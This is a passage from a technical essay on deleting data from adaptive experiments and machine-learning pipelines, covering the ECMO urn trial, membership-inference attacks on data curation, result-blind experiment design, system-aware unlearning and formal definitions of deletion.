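The later assignments therefore favour "died" over "survived" by 5 to 1. A reader who starts from even odds ends up 83% sure that the infant died, or 95% sure if they start from the doctors' estimate of 80% mortality.

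No single assignment provides much evidence. After $n$ ECMO draws in a row, the ratio is $(n+2)/2$, so it is 1.5 after the first draw and rises by 0.5 with each further draw. The eighth draw alone multiplies the odds by just 1.11. The evidence builds up because the ball added for the second infant stays in the urn and affects every later draw.

The same calculation shows what happens to conclusions about the treatment. Let $p$ be the chance of surviving on conventional care, with a flat prior that is independent of the survival chance on ECMO. The second infant's death lowers the mean of $p$ from 1/2 to 1/3. Likelihood removal puts it back at 1/2, because no other infant in the trial had conventional care. A reader who knows the urn rule instead weights each value of $p$ by

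$$p\cdot\tfrac{3}{55} + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{3}{11} \;\propto\; 5-4p,$$

which gives a mean of 7/18, or about 0.39. Two-thirds of the deleted death's effect on the estimate is still there.

A reader can sometimes work out the deleted outcome from the stopping rule. According to Bartlett and colleagues, randomisation ended once ten balls of one type had been added to the urn. The first infant and the eight later survivors account for nine ECMO balls, so the tenth must have come from the second infant's death. A reader who knows this rule, and knows that randomisation ended after ten infants, can recover the deleted outcome with certainty. Ware instead describes a total of ten infants fixed in advance. In that case a reader can't learn the outcome from the stopping point, but the choice of ECMO for the last two infants still suggests that the second infant died, because otherwise both treatments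 would have had perfect records. The hospital would need to settle this small discrepancy between the papers before it could tell the family what the deletion had achieved.

It could go further and delete the second infant's treatment as well as the outcome. An ECMO ball goes into the urn after either a death on conventional care or a survival on ECMO, so the reader could still infer that an ECMO ball was added, but not whether the infant had lived. This would protect the family much better, but it would do little for somebody who wanted the datum deleted because it was wrong, since either result counts in favour of ECMO.

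According to the last row of the table, if the second outcome had never entered the urn, there would have been an 80% chance that at least one of the next eight infants drew conventional care. Nobody can know how that infant would have fared. The assignments are also weak evidence of whether the second infant's death was used at all, since they favour its having been counted by only 15 to 11.

Ware's own trial, in Boston, used a rule that can reveal more. His team randomised infants evenly until the fourth death in either group, then gave every later infant the other treatment. Four of the ten infants on conventional care died and none of the nine on ECMO did, so the trial switched to ECMO. If someone deleted one of those four deaths, the record would show three deaths followed by a switch that required four. The team did not immediately tell the doctors in charge of recruitment and care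 that randomisation had ended, but the doctors soon worked it out because every new infant was getting ECMO. They inferred the state of the trial, rather than one infant's outcome, from the later choices alone.

### Whether the assignments count as evidence

Statisticians disagreed for years about how to analyse the Michigan trial. Connor's *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trial Design* lists twelve published p-values for its results, ranging from 0.00049 to 1, and a thirteenth listed as "undefined". A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to ECMO if the two treatments were equally good. To compute one, an analyst has to decide which other results could have occurred, and in this trial that depends on the urn.

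Begg (1990), in *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials*, compares five of these calculations. L. J. Wei, one of the two inventors of the urn rule, had obtained a p-value of 0.051. This figure can be reproduced by holding the outcomes fixed in their actual order and calculating how often the urn would have assigned ECMO to all eleven survivors. For an analysis that ignored the urn, Wei gave a p-value of 0.001. Begg replied that a more conventional analysis without the urn gives 0.083, or 1 in 12, which is the chance that the one infant who died was also the one who had conventional care, taking it as given that there was one of each.

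Bringing the urn back into that analysis raises the p-value to 0.28. If the analyst also takes the order of the outcomes as given, it rises to 0.62. This is because a death on conventional care makes a long run of ECMO draws likely, whereas a death on ECMO would have made one much less likely. Given those outcomes in that order, and given that the urn sent exactly one infant to conventional care, the probability that it sent the second infant is 62%. (The three p-values that use the urn treat all twelve assignments as random draws, although the last two were not.) In this last analysis, the trial provides almost no evidence for ECMO, because the long run of ECMO assignments resulted mostly from the second infant's death.

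Bayesians had no such difficulty, because the urn is an ignorable design when the record is complete. Kass and Greenhouse (1989) and Lin and Wei (1989) both make this point in replies to Ware's paper, each titled *Comment*. Lin and Wei add that it is less clear what a frequentist should do.

Berry (1989), in *Comment*, puts the Bayesian case most strongly, using an example about driving to work. Route A takes about 30 minutes on each of five days, and route B takes about 20 minutes on each of the next five. He concludes that B is faster. He thinks it makes no difference whether he chose the routes himself or tossed a coin each morning, as long as he tells the reader everything he knew when he chose, including any radio traffic reports.

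Deleting a result breaks that condition. The second infant's outcome affected the later choices, but the reader can no longer see it. A Bayesian who rightly ignored the urn in 1989 would now need it to derive the weighting by $5-4p$. A frequentist needed the urn all along, and after the deletion would no longer know how many balls of each type it held at each draw.

### Private images that choose public ones

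The ECMO trial had only eight informative choices. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine-learning process with millions. This process, *data curation*, selects the most useful training data from a large pool. A hospital with a few hundred sensitive scans could use them to pick out relevant public images, then train a model only on those images. Because the model has never processed the scans, one might expect it to reveal nothing about them.

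The public pool in the study contained 12.8 million captioned images. Six standard research datasets stood in for private data: four of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Food101), one of satellite images (RESISC45) and one of medical images (PatchCamelyon). The researchers tested two selection rules, both of which score every public image and keep those with the highest scores.

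The first rule looks for the closest match. A neural network turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called an embedding, such that similar images get similar lists. If $T$ is the private set, the score of a public image is its similarity to the nearest private image:

$$s(x) = \max_{t \in T}\, \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(t)\big).$$

The second rule, TRAK, estimates how much training on a public image would improve a model's performance on each private image. It uses gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would change in response to an example. A public image's score is the average of these estimates over the whole private set, so each private image contributes only a small share of it. Under the first rule, a single private image determines the whole score.

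Wahdany and colleagues tested both rules with *membership inference*, an attack in which someone who has a data point tries to find out whether it was in a dataset. Their attacker knows the public pool, the selection rule and a list of candidate images, and tries to find out which candidates the owner used. The attacker can run the selection rule on random subsets of the candidates to learn how including a given image changes the output. The main measure of success is the share of used images that the attacker identifies while wrongly naming 1% of the unused ones, compared with the 1% that guessing would identify.

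Membership inference is a different task from the one in the ECMO example, where the reader knew that the second infant had taken part and wanted to learn the outcome. The reason for the deletion determines which kind of attack matters. If a hospital used cancer patients' scans to select data, confirming that someone's scan was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. Membership inference matters less for a hazardous laboratory protocol, because anyone able to test whether the protocol was used already has it.

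### Scores, selected images and the trained model

The attack is easiest when the attacker can see the scores. With a private set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack on the closest-match rule identified 98.4% of the used images. Each score equals the similarity to one private image, so the attacker can look for the candidate that produces that exact score. The attacker can also rule out from the set any candidate that would have produced a higher score than the one observed.

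The selected images carry less information, since the attacker learns only whether each public image was selected. Wahdany and colleagues start from a guess at the private set, run the selection, compare the result with the real one and revise the guess. For the closest-match rule, this recovered every private image that influenced the scores, but many had no influence. In PatchCamelyon, 98% of the images were not the closest match for any of the 12.8 million public images, compared with 34% in STL-10. If the owner deleted one of these images, the selection would contain no trace of it, since the rule would have made the same choices without it.

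Averaging protects private images better when there are many of them. In the main comparison across datasets, attacks on TRAK's scores and selections did hardly better than guessing. But with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack on TRAK's scores identified all the used ones. Adding one image to a private set of size $m$ shifts the average by an amount proportional to $1/m$, while the random variation from the other images shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is ten times higher with 100 private images than with 10,000. This is a problem because owners of small, sensitive datasets have the most reason to use curation. Large sets are not reliably safe either. In a separate test that started from 25,000 private images, the attack on TRAK's scores still ranked a used image above an unused one about 94% of the time.

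Under the closest-match rule, a larger private set instead helps by exposing fewer of its images, because fewer are the closest match for anything. The exposed images remain as easy to identify as before.

To attack the finished model, the attacker has to plant altered examples in the public pool before the selection. Each one is designed so that the rule will select it only if a particular private image is in the set, and so that training on it leaves a detectable mark on the model. The attacker then queries the model to look for the mark. Five such examples left a detectable mark even among a million training images, and anyone who collects a public pool from the web may pick up examples like these without noticing.

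With 100 private satellite images, this attack identified 21.4% of those used under the closest-match rule. TRAK was more vulnerable than that rule when the private set was small, but the attack on it weakened quickly as the set grew. Training a large model for every test was impractical, so the researchers checked separately that the mark was detectable and then recorded only whether the rule selected the planted examples. The success rates therefore assume that the attacker always reads the mark correctly.

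None of these attacks uses the owner's copy of the private images, so they would work equally well if the owner deleted that copy after the selection and kept everything else. The attack on the model requires someone to have planted examples in advance, so someone who became interested only after the deletion and could only query the model could not use it. But anyone can analyse published scores or a published selection, even years later.

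The study also shows that the effect of the retraining standard depends on what counts as "training." If the term covers only the final step, deleting a private image requires no change to the model, because that image was never in the training data. The standard has an effect here only if it treats selection and training as one algorithm and requires the owner to rerun both.

The owner can do that, because the public pool still exists. Wahdany and colleagues tried something similar as a defence. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as the private set, removed the 5% that their attack identified most easily, and reran the closest-match selection. The attack became more successful against the remaining images. The removed images had been the closest match for 31% of the public pool, and other private images took their place. More than 80% of the private images became easier to identify, and 1.8%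 became exposed for the first time. Removing a random 5% made little difference. Rerunning the selection can therefore remove one person's influence but expose other people.

### Adding noise to the selection

Wahdany and colleagues also built differentially private versions of both rules. For the closest-match rule, they added random noise to each similarity before taking the largest. For TRAK, they limited the size of each private image's gradient and added noise to the average. The table gives the share of used images that the attack on the scores identified while wrongly flagging 1% of unused images, again for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

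| Version | Closest match | TRAK |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 100$ | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 1.1% | 1.7% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$ the attack does little better than guessing, but the formal guarantee is weak, because it allows an outcome to be about 22,000 times as probable with a given image as without it. Most of the evidence for protection therefore comes from the failure of this one attack, which the researchers calibrated on selections without noise. An attack calibrated on noisy selections might do better.

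The guarantee for the closest-match rule is weaker still than the table suggests. The researchers set the amount of noise as if the rule released a single score, but it computes 12.8 million scores from the same private images, and privacy losses accumulate across releases. TRAK avoids this problem because the noise goes into the average once and every score is computed from that noisy average. (A later section gives the general bound on what noisy choices can reveal.)

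A simpler change to the closest-match rule worked almost as well against this attack. When the researchers scored public images by their similarity to the average of all the private embeddings, the attack identified only 1.6% of the used images, even without noise. This scoring favors images that resemble the private set as a whole, so it may miss public images that closely match one unusual private image.

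Wahdany and colleagues leave to future work a thorough study of how much the noise reduces usefulness. If a deletion request comes after the images were selected without noise, adding noise to the scores at that point cannot withdraw a list of images that others have already downloaded.

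## Choosing experiments without looking at results

A later choice can reveal a deleted result only if the design rule used that result. Some rules use only the list of experiments already done, not their results. In one common kind of model, using the results as well would not reduce uncertainty any faster.

### Measuring where uncertainty is largest

Suppose $\theta$ is a list of unknown numbers and each experiment measures a weighted sum of them, with the weights given by $x$:

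$$y = x^\top\theta + \text{noise}.$$

Let the noise be Gaussian with a known variance $\sigma^2$. Let the prior be Gaussian too, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, a table that holds the variance of each unknown and the covariance of each pair. After $t$ experiments the posterior is again Gaussian, with covariance and mean

$$\Sigma_t = \Big(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma_t\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i x_i.$$

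The results $y_i$ appear in the mean but not in the covariance. The remaining variance of the quantity that experiment $x$ measures is $x^\top\Sigma_t x$, and anyone who knows where the earlier measurements were can calculate it without knowing their results. A rule that always measures where this variance is largest therefore never uses a result. If the noise is the same everywhere, this rule also maximises expected information gain, because the gain is $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + x^\top\Sigma_t x/\sigma^2)$ bits, which rises with the variance.

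A laboratory wants to estimate two unknown numbers with independent priors of variance 1, and its measurements have noise of variance 1. It can measure the first number (direction $e_1$), the second (direction $e_2$) or their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ (the diagonal), and it always picks the direction with the largest variance. All three variances start at 1, so its first choice is random. If it measures $e_1$, the variances become 1/2 for $e_1$, 1 for $e_2$ and 3/4 for the diagonal. A reading of 3 puts the estimate of the first number at 1.5 and a reading of −3 puts it at −1.5, but the laboratory measures $e_2$ next in both cases.

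If someone deletes the reading but leaves the note that the laboratory measured $e_1$, the later choices give no information about the reading's value. The design factors are the same for every value the reading might have had, so likelihood removal gives the right posterior even for a reader who knows the rule. Simple averages are also unbiased, because the number of measurements in each direction doesn't depend on the results, and so the covariance in Shin and colleagues' formula is zero.

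Deleting the whole datum, including the fact that the laboratory measured $e_1$, is less successful. The reader can still see that the second measurement was of $e_2$. If the first had also been of $e_2$, the laboratory would have measured $e_1$ next. If the first had been along the diagonal, $e_1$ and $e_2$ would have tied at 3/4, and the laboratory would have picked $e_2$ half the time. The reader's probability that $e_1$ was measured first therefore rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If the third measurement is of $e_2$ again or along the diagonal, the reader can be certain that $e_1$ came first, because after the diagonal and $e_2$ the laboratory would have measured $e_1$.

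None of this is information about $\theta$, so if the laboratory deleted the datum because of a faulty reading, it doesn't matter. But it matters a great deal if $x$ is the sensitive part, such as a hazardous protocol. For a patient, $x$ might be age and medical history, with the diagnosis as $y$.

A rule that ignores results also lets the laboratory list all its measurements before it starts. In the linear model, this has no disadvantage if the only aim is to reduce uncertainty. In other settings, it can require more tests. In the earlier example with eight possible threshold doses, a laboratory that looks at each result finds the threshold in three tests, while a list fixed in advance needs seven. This is because only a test at dose 4, for instance, can distinguish a threshold of 4 from a threshold of 5.

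### How results get back in

The argument depends on knowing the noise variance, which laboratories often estimate from their results. Suppose the prior variance is 1 along $e_1$ and 0.2 along $e_2$, and the laboratory has measured $e_1$ twice. If the noise variance is $s$, the remaining variance along $e_1$ is $s/(s+2)$, which is above 0.2 when $s$ is above 0.5. The laboratory estimates $s$ as half the squared difference between its two readings. It therefore moves on to $e_2$ if the readings differ by less than 1, and otherwise measures $e_1$ a third time. If the first reading was 2.0 and someone deletes the second, a reader who sees the laboratory move on to $e_2$ still knows that the deleted reading was between 1.0 and 3.0.

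Smoothness causes the same trouble. A *Gaussian process* is a model of an unknown function, such as yield as a function of temperature, in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs and so determines how smooth the function is. The variance of a new measurement at $x$, given data $D$, is

$$\sigma_D^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_{x,D}\,(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\,k_{D,x} + \sigma_w^2,$$

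where $K$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of measured inputs, $k_{x,D}$ and $k_{D,x}$ hold those between $x$ and each measured input, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. With the kernel and the noise fixed, no result appears here either. But Wendl, Englesson and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting to Improve*, choose the noise variance that best explains the observed results, allowing for a prior, so the whole expression depends on those results. People often fit the kernel in a similar way. If neighbouring inputs gave very different results, the fitted function is rougher, the variance between measured inputs goes up, and the rule spaces its next measurements more closely. Anyone who later sees the close spacing can guess that the deleted results jumped around.

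A rule that looks for high outcomes uses results directly. GP-UCB, a common one, works like UCB1 but uses a multiple of the standard deviation as the bonus it adds to the predicted mean. In the example with three directions, suppose the multiple is 1 and the first reading, from $e_1$, is $y$. The totals are then $0.5y + 0.71$ for $e_1$, exactly 1 for $e_2$, and $0.35y + 0.87$ for the diagonal. The laboratory picks $e_2$ if $y$ is below about 0.38, the diagonal if $y$ is between 0.38 and 1.09, and $e_1$ again if $y$ is higher. If the laboratory later deletes $y$, the record of which direction it picked still shows which of these ranges $y$ was in.

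A rule that considers only uncertainty can still use results if the model isn't linear and Gaussian. For a coin with a flat prior, two heads and two tails leave a posterior variance of 0.036, while four heads leave 0.020. Someone who always tosses the coin they are least sure about is therefore choosing based on the results.

### Storing only the points that needed a label

Lu and colleagues use a rule that ignores results to make deletion efficient in selective sampling, where an algorithm chooses which points to have labelled. They start from the view that the realistic danger is an attacker who breaks in after the deletion and copies whatever the system has kept. The retraining standard protects against an attacker who knows all the remaining data and can rerun the training on them.

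Their definition, *system-aware unlearning*, covers everything such a person would find. Let $I(D, U)$ be the full contents of the system after it has trained on a dataset $D$ and deleted the points $U$, including the model, any stored data and any working figures. The system meets the definition if every dataset $D$ has a subset $C$ such that, for every set of deletions $U$,

$$I(D, U) \quad\text{and}\quad I(C \setminus U, \varnothing)$$

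are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable. (The symbol $\varnothing$ means that there were no deletions, and $C \setminus U$ is $C$ without the points in $U$.) The subset may depend on the data but not on who later asks for deletion. Requiring $C = D$ and counting only the model gives back the retraining standard.

The definition suits algorithms that rely on a small part of their data. For example, a hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of the gap affect the answer. If $C$ is the set of edge points, deleting any other point requires no work. Deleting an edge point requires refitting the gap to only the other points in $C$, even though retraining on all the remaining data might have produced new edge points.

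For linear classification, Lu and colleagues take their labelling rule from earlier work by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona. Each of the $T$ points is a vector $x$ of length at most 1, its label is +1 or −1, and the average label at $x$ is assumed to be $x^\top\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$. The rule, the *BBQSampler*, starts with the matrix $A_0 = \lambda I$ and asks for the label of $x_t$ only if

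$$x_t^\top A_{t-1}^{-1}x_t > T^{-\kappa}.$$

If the algorithm requests the label, it stores the point with its label and adds $x_t x_t^\top$ to the matrix. Otherwise it discards the point. The parameter $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how low the threshold is.

With $\lambda = 1$, the left-hand side is the remaining variance from the example with three directions, which was 1/2, 1 and 3/4 after a measurement of $e_1$. The BBQSampler queries a label when the stored points cover the current point's direction poorly, regardless of what the earlier labels were.

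The classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w = A^{-1}b$ and $b$ is the sum of $yx$ over the stored points. To delete a stored point, the system removes it from the store, subtracts $xx^\top$ from $A$ and $yx$ from $b$, and recalculates $w$. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and the store holds $e_1$ with label +1 and $e_2$ with label −1, then $w = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Deleting the first point changes $w$ to $(0, -\tfrac12)$, the same $w$ that training on the second point alone gives. This update is likelihood removal because $w$ is the posterior mean of the linear model with unit noise.

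For the definition to hold, a rerun on the stored points that are left must store all of them again. It does, because the labelling rule is *monotone* under deletion. Taking a stored point $x_j$ out of the matrix changes the left-hand side for any later point $x$ to

$$x^\top (A - x_j x_j^\top)^{-1} x = x^\top A^{-1}x + \frac{(x^\top A^{-1}x_j)^2}{1 - x_j^\top A^{-1}x_j}.$$

The added term can't be negative, so a point that was above the threshold stays above it. In other words, the deletion can't improve coverage of a direction that was already poorly covered.

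The proof keeps the threshold fixed, and an implementation must do the same. For example, if four points all equal $e_1$ and $\lambda = \kappa = 1$, the threshold is 1/4 and the left-hand sides are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the rule stores the first three points. If we delete one of these and rerun the rule on the other two, it stores both when the threshold stays at 1/4, but only one if the program recalculates the threshold as 1/2 for a dataset of two.

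### Memory, capacity and labels

The number of stored points is at most of order $d\,T^{\kappa}\log T$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $\kappa = 1/2$, going from a million points to a hundred million raises this bound about thirteenfold. The system must also store the matrix $A$, which has $d^2$ entries. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that, under the retraining standard, exact deletion for linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset. This kind of storage saving is therefore possible only under a different definition of deletion.

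Accuracy limits how many stored points the system can lose. If every point's average label is at least $\gamma$ away from zero, the guarantee covers a number of deletions of order

$$K = \frac{\gamma^2\, T^{\kappa}}{d\,\log T\,\log(1/q)},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sets $\lambda$ equal to the number of deletions it plans for. Raising $\kappa$ allows more deletions but also means more storage and a weaker bound on the classifier's errors. Points outside the store don't count towards $K$, and deleting them takes no work at all. If everyone is equally likely to ask for deletion, most requests are of this kind.

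In a test on 249,215 records of shopping data with 600 features, the system stored 13.1% of the records. Lu and colleagues then deleted 80,000 records, all with the same label. The deletions took 58 seconds in total, compared with 579 for exact retraining, and accuracy stayed comparable. On synthetic data with a clear gap between the classes, the system stored 0.6% of the points and took half a second, compared with 27 seconds.

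Many selective sampling rules depend on the labels, typically because the system requests a new label only where the current classifier's prediction is uncertain. These rules can be more accurate, but they aren't monotone. Suppose every point is $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, so that $w$ is the sum of the labels divided by one plus the number of labels. The system requests another label as long as $w$ is between −1/2 and 1/2, inclusive. The labels +1, −1 and +1 give $w$ = 1/2, 0 and 1/4, so the system requests a fourth. Suppose someone then deletes the −1. On a rerun, $w$ reaches 2/3 after the two positive labels, and the system never requests the fourth. The system would have to rerun the selection to find out which stored points to drop.

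Leaving the store unchanged would also reveal the deleted label. If the second label had been +1, $w$ would have been 2/3 and the rule would have stopped there. The third label is in the store, so the second must have been −1. The BBQSampler can't reveal a label this way. Lu and colleagues accept a slightly less accurate classifier in exchange for deletion that takes less computation, and they say nobody knows how much accuracy the label-based rules would lose after deletions.

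### What the store can still reveal

The BBQSampler doesn't meet the retraining standard. In the example with four copies of $e_1$, the rule skipped the fourth because the first three had covered that direction. After the first is deleted, retraining with the same threshold would store the other three, but the system holds only two. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by arguing that an attacker could not know about the skipped points.

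They support the argument with a theorem about *mutual information*, the average number of bits that seeing one thing reveals about another. It asserts that, however the data and the deletion requests arise, the stored points left after deletion reveal no more about the deleted points than the full remaining data would:

$$\mathrm{MI}(U;\, C \setminus U) \le \mathrm{MI}(U;\, D \setminus U).$$

The proof divides the remaining data into a stored part and an unstored part, and uses the fact that seeing both parts reveals at least as much as seeing one. Lu and colleagues repeat the theorem on their conference poster and explain that the subset is fixed before any request arrives.

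The theorem is false as stated. The proof assumes that someone who has the full remaining data also knows which points the system stored, but they don't. Even if the stored subset doesn't depend on who asks for deletion, it depends on what the deleted points were.

Two points are enough to show this. Let $\lambda = \kappa = 1$, so the threshold is 1/2. The first point is $e_1$ or $e_2$ with equal probability, and its owner later deletes it. The second point is always $e_1$. The rule always stores the first point. If the first point was $e_1$, the left-hand side for the second point is 1/2, which is not above the threshold, so the rule skips it. If the first point was $e_2$, the left-hand side is 1, so the rule stores the second point.

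| Deleted first point | Full remaining data | Store after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | $e_1$ | empty |
| $e_2$ | $e_1$ | $e_1$ |

The full remaining data are the same in both cases, so they reveal nothing about the deleted point, whereas the store reveals its one bit completely. This doesn't depend on the tie at exactly 1/2, because for any $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 the threshold is between 1/2 and 1 and the outcome is the same. The system also meets the definition of system-aware unlearning exactly, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, so the definition permits this leak.

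In the paper's defense, one could reply that the attacker in this example knows too much. An empty store is informative only to somebody who knows that a second person was in the data and that this person's point was $e_1$, which most attackers wouldn't know.

But with more data the attacker needs to know much less. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each independently of type $e_1$ or type $e_2$ with equal chance. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 1/2$, which gives a threshold of 0.01. After $n$ stored points of one type, the left-hand side for that type is $1/(n+1)$, so the rule stores the first 99 people of each type and skips everybody else. The first person then asks for deletion. An attacker who finds 98 people of type $e_1$ and 99 of type $e_2$ knows that the deleted person was of type $e_1$. The attacker needs to know the rule and that both types are common, but nothing about any particular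 person the system skipped. Because the types are independent, a full list of the other 9,999 people's types would have revealed nothing about the first person's type.

Retraining would have hidden the gap, because the rule would have stored the hundredth person of type $e_1$ and left 99 of each. Lu and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary. To retrain, the system would have to keep at least some of the people it skipped, which would give up part of the memory saving.

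Real data rarely fall into two neat types. With hundreds of features, an attacker would have to look for a direction that the store covers less well than the rule would have left it, and a single deletion might be hard to spot. An attacker may not always detect the deletion, but the theorem can't be used to rule out detection. The inequality does hold for another of the paper's examples, in which the system keeps a random sample chosen without looking at the data, because a deleted person's details then had no effect on who else was kept. Even in the examples where the inequality fails, the store reveals only the deleted person's features $x$ and not the label, because the rule never used the label.

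### Removing data from Gaussian-process models

Most recent work on removing data from Gaussian-process models aims to improve predictions rather than protect privacy. Wendl and colleagues look for data that make a model worse in the region that matters for the task, as measured by the predictive variance there. If the noise variance is fixed, removing a point can only raise the predictive variance or leave it unchanged, so no data would count as harmful. Removal can help when the noise variance is estimated. If the kernel can't describe some of the data, the mismatch raises the noise estimate, which makes predictions less certain everywhere.

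For each data point, the algorithm estimates how much information would be lost by removing it and how far the noise estimate would fall. It removes the point with the best net effect, estimates the noise again, and repeats until no further removal seems to help. On stock-market data, it reduced the average squared error in the target region from 0.089 to 0.064 over 100 random training samples, though the results varied widely between samples.

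Wendl and colleagues also adapt the method to *Bayesian optimisation*, the search for the highest value of an unknown function, in which the algorithm chooses its own experiments. Before each choice, it finds the inputs where the maximum could still be and temporarily drops the data points that make predictions there less certain. It uses the model without those points to pick the next input, adds the result to the full record, and restores every point before the next round. On eight standard test functions with 50 evaluations each, it came consistently close to the best possible value, while its competitors' performance varied from function to function.

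A dropped point no longer influences the next choice, but it keeps its influence on earlier ones. The algorithm doesn't revisit the experiments that the point led it to run, and for this purpose it doesn't need to, because their results are still sound. For someone who wanted to forget a result, the method would be worse than doing nothing, because the choice of which points to drop depends on the results and so gives them another way to influence later choices.

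A second version, for a simulated cart that learns to balance a pole, deletes points permanently. The pole's motion is close to linear only when it is nearly upright, and early failures fill the record with motion that a linear model can't describe. After deleting that experience, the algorithm learned the task with a linear model, while a standard method that kept everything failed. But the deleted experience had already affected how the cart behaved, and therefore the data collected later. Each round also trains on a store of simulated experience, and the published procedure never removes what earlier models added to it.

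Two other methods deal with functions that change over time, where old data become misleading. *Efficient Local Unlearning for Gaussian Processes with Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a method that removes points wherever it detects a change. It chooses the points whose removal would raise the variance most, so the model becomes almost as uncertain there as it was before any data. Wendl and colleagues remove points to make the model more certain, so the two methods could treat the same point in opposite ways. *This Too Shall Pass* (2024) compares the model's present and future predictions with and without an old observation. An observation can have almost no effect on those predictions and still have led the laboratory to run half the experiments in its record.

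## What should count as deletion

A laboratory that deletes an early result must decide what to do about the experiments that result led it to run. Published definitions of deletion disagree on this point, and the A/B/C example is small enough to try each one on. Suppose experiment A is a test on a volunteer, Alice. Her test reported 1, so the laboratory ran B, and B succeeded. Alice now asks the laboratory to delete her report.

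### Taking the remaining data as given

The retraining standard gives 0.636, the same answer as likelihood removal. It starts from the remaining data and doesn't account for how the laboratory came to have them.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, think definitions of this kind work well for a fixed database supplied at the start, but miss what happens when a system and its users keep reacting to each other.

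A defender can reply that the narrow standard is useful because anyone with the remaining data can check the answer by recalculating it, and because the laboratory keeps B's result, which is a sound measurement whatever prompted it. A wider standard, which also requires rerunning the design rule, suits the owner of a public image pool better than the laboratory, because the laboratory might then need a result from C.

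*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that retraining can also expose deleted and undeleted data. A later section covers that problem and Chourasia and Shah's stricter definition for deletion requests that depend on earlier outputs.

### As if the datum had never existed

Garg and colleagues want deletion to leave the system, and everybody who dealt with it, as they would have been if the system had never received the data. Erasing a file may not achieve this, because if a server stores files side by side, the gap shows that a file was there and how large it was.

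The formal version compares two executions. In the real one, a requester sends data to the system and later has all of it deleted, while everybody else (the *environment*) goes on dealing with the system. In the ideal one, the requester stays silent throughout. Write $s$ for what the system holds at the end and $v$ for everything the environment has seen. For every environment, every requester and every yes-or-no test $g$, the definition requires

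$$\big|\Pr[g(s_{\text{real}}, v_{\text{real}}) = 1] - \Pr[g(s_{\text{ideal}}, v_{\text{ideal}}) = 1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Negligible" is a technical term meaning that the gap shrinks extremely fast as the designer raises a security setting, such as key length. Later authors call this definition of deletion *deletion-as-confidentiality*.

A simple test is whether the laboratory asked anyone to run B. Under the deterministic rule, it requests B with probability 1 after Alice reports 1, but would have done so with probability 0.5 if she had stayed silent. The difference is 0.5, or 0.25 under the randomised rule, and neither is negligible. The laboratory therefore violates the definition when it requests B, before Alice has asked for anything, and no later deletion can repair this. If nobody outside the system knew about the request, the laboratory could still comply by tossing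 a coin and, on tails, discarding B's result and running C instead.

Garg and colleagues also describe a weaker variant, in which the system may keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted. This variant compares Alice's actual report with a different one. It doesn't help here, because a report of 0 would have led to C. The gap grows to 1 under the deterministic rule and 0.5 under the randomised one.

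The definition allows one kind of dependence. Suppose a system computes a secret code from a user's name, and the user then stores that code under a second account and deletes the first. The code still contains information about the name, but the system has no way to detect that the text in the second account came from the first. The definition therefore covers only requesters who pass nothing on to the environment and who delete everything they sent. This exception doesn't apply to the laboratory, because its own rule connected Alice's report to B.

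The usual complaint about deletion-as-confidentiality is that it forbids too much. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a public bulletin board. If Bob reads a message that Alice posted, what he has seen depends on Alice, so the board violates the definition even if she never requests deletion. Any laboratory that uses one person's result to decide what to ask someone else to do also violates it.

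Garg and colleagues' definition handles some of these cases. A small storage company might keep its customers' files on servers rented from a larger company. If the larger company also honours deletion requests, the definition can compare what the two companies hold afterwards and leave out what passed between them. The larger company is then at fault for any trace that remains. An outside contractor that ran B could be in the same position as the larger company if it kept only computer records, but its technicians would still remember running B.

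*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) goes further and argues that deletion and privacy are separate notions. In its definition, a program that sees only what other parties have seen must be able to reconstruct whatever the system still holds after the deletion. Cohen and colleagues object that, under this definition, a bulletin board that records who has read each message would never have to delete a message somebody had read.

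In the A/B/C example, an outsider who saw the request for B and knows both the deterministic rule and that Alice took part can work out that her report was 1. A program could do the same, so the definition would, oddly, let the laboratory keep the report itself. It would require less deletion from laboratories whose choices reveal more about the data.

### Letting past effects on other people stand

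Cohen and colleagues propose *deletion-as-control*. A system may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, her data may influence what the system holds and does only through the effects they have already had on other people. If Bob copied Alice's posts from the bulletin board and reposted them under his own name, the board must delete her posts but can keep his.

This definition also compares two executions:

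- In the real execution, the system uses random bits $R$ and deals with Alice and with everybody else. The execution ends when the system has processed Alice's deletion request, leaving it in state $s$. Let $q$ be the messages that everybody else sent to the system.
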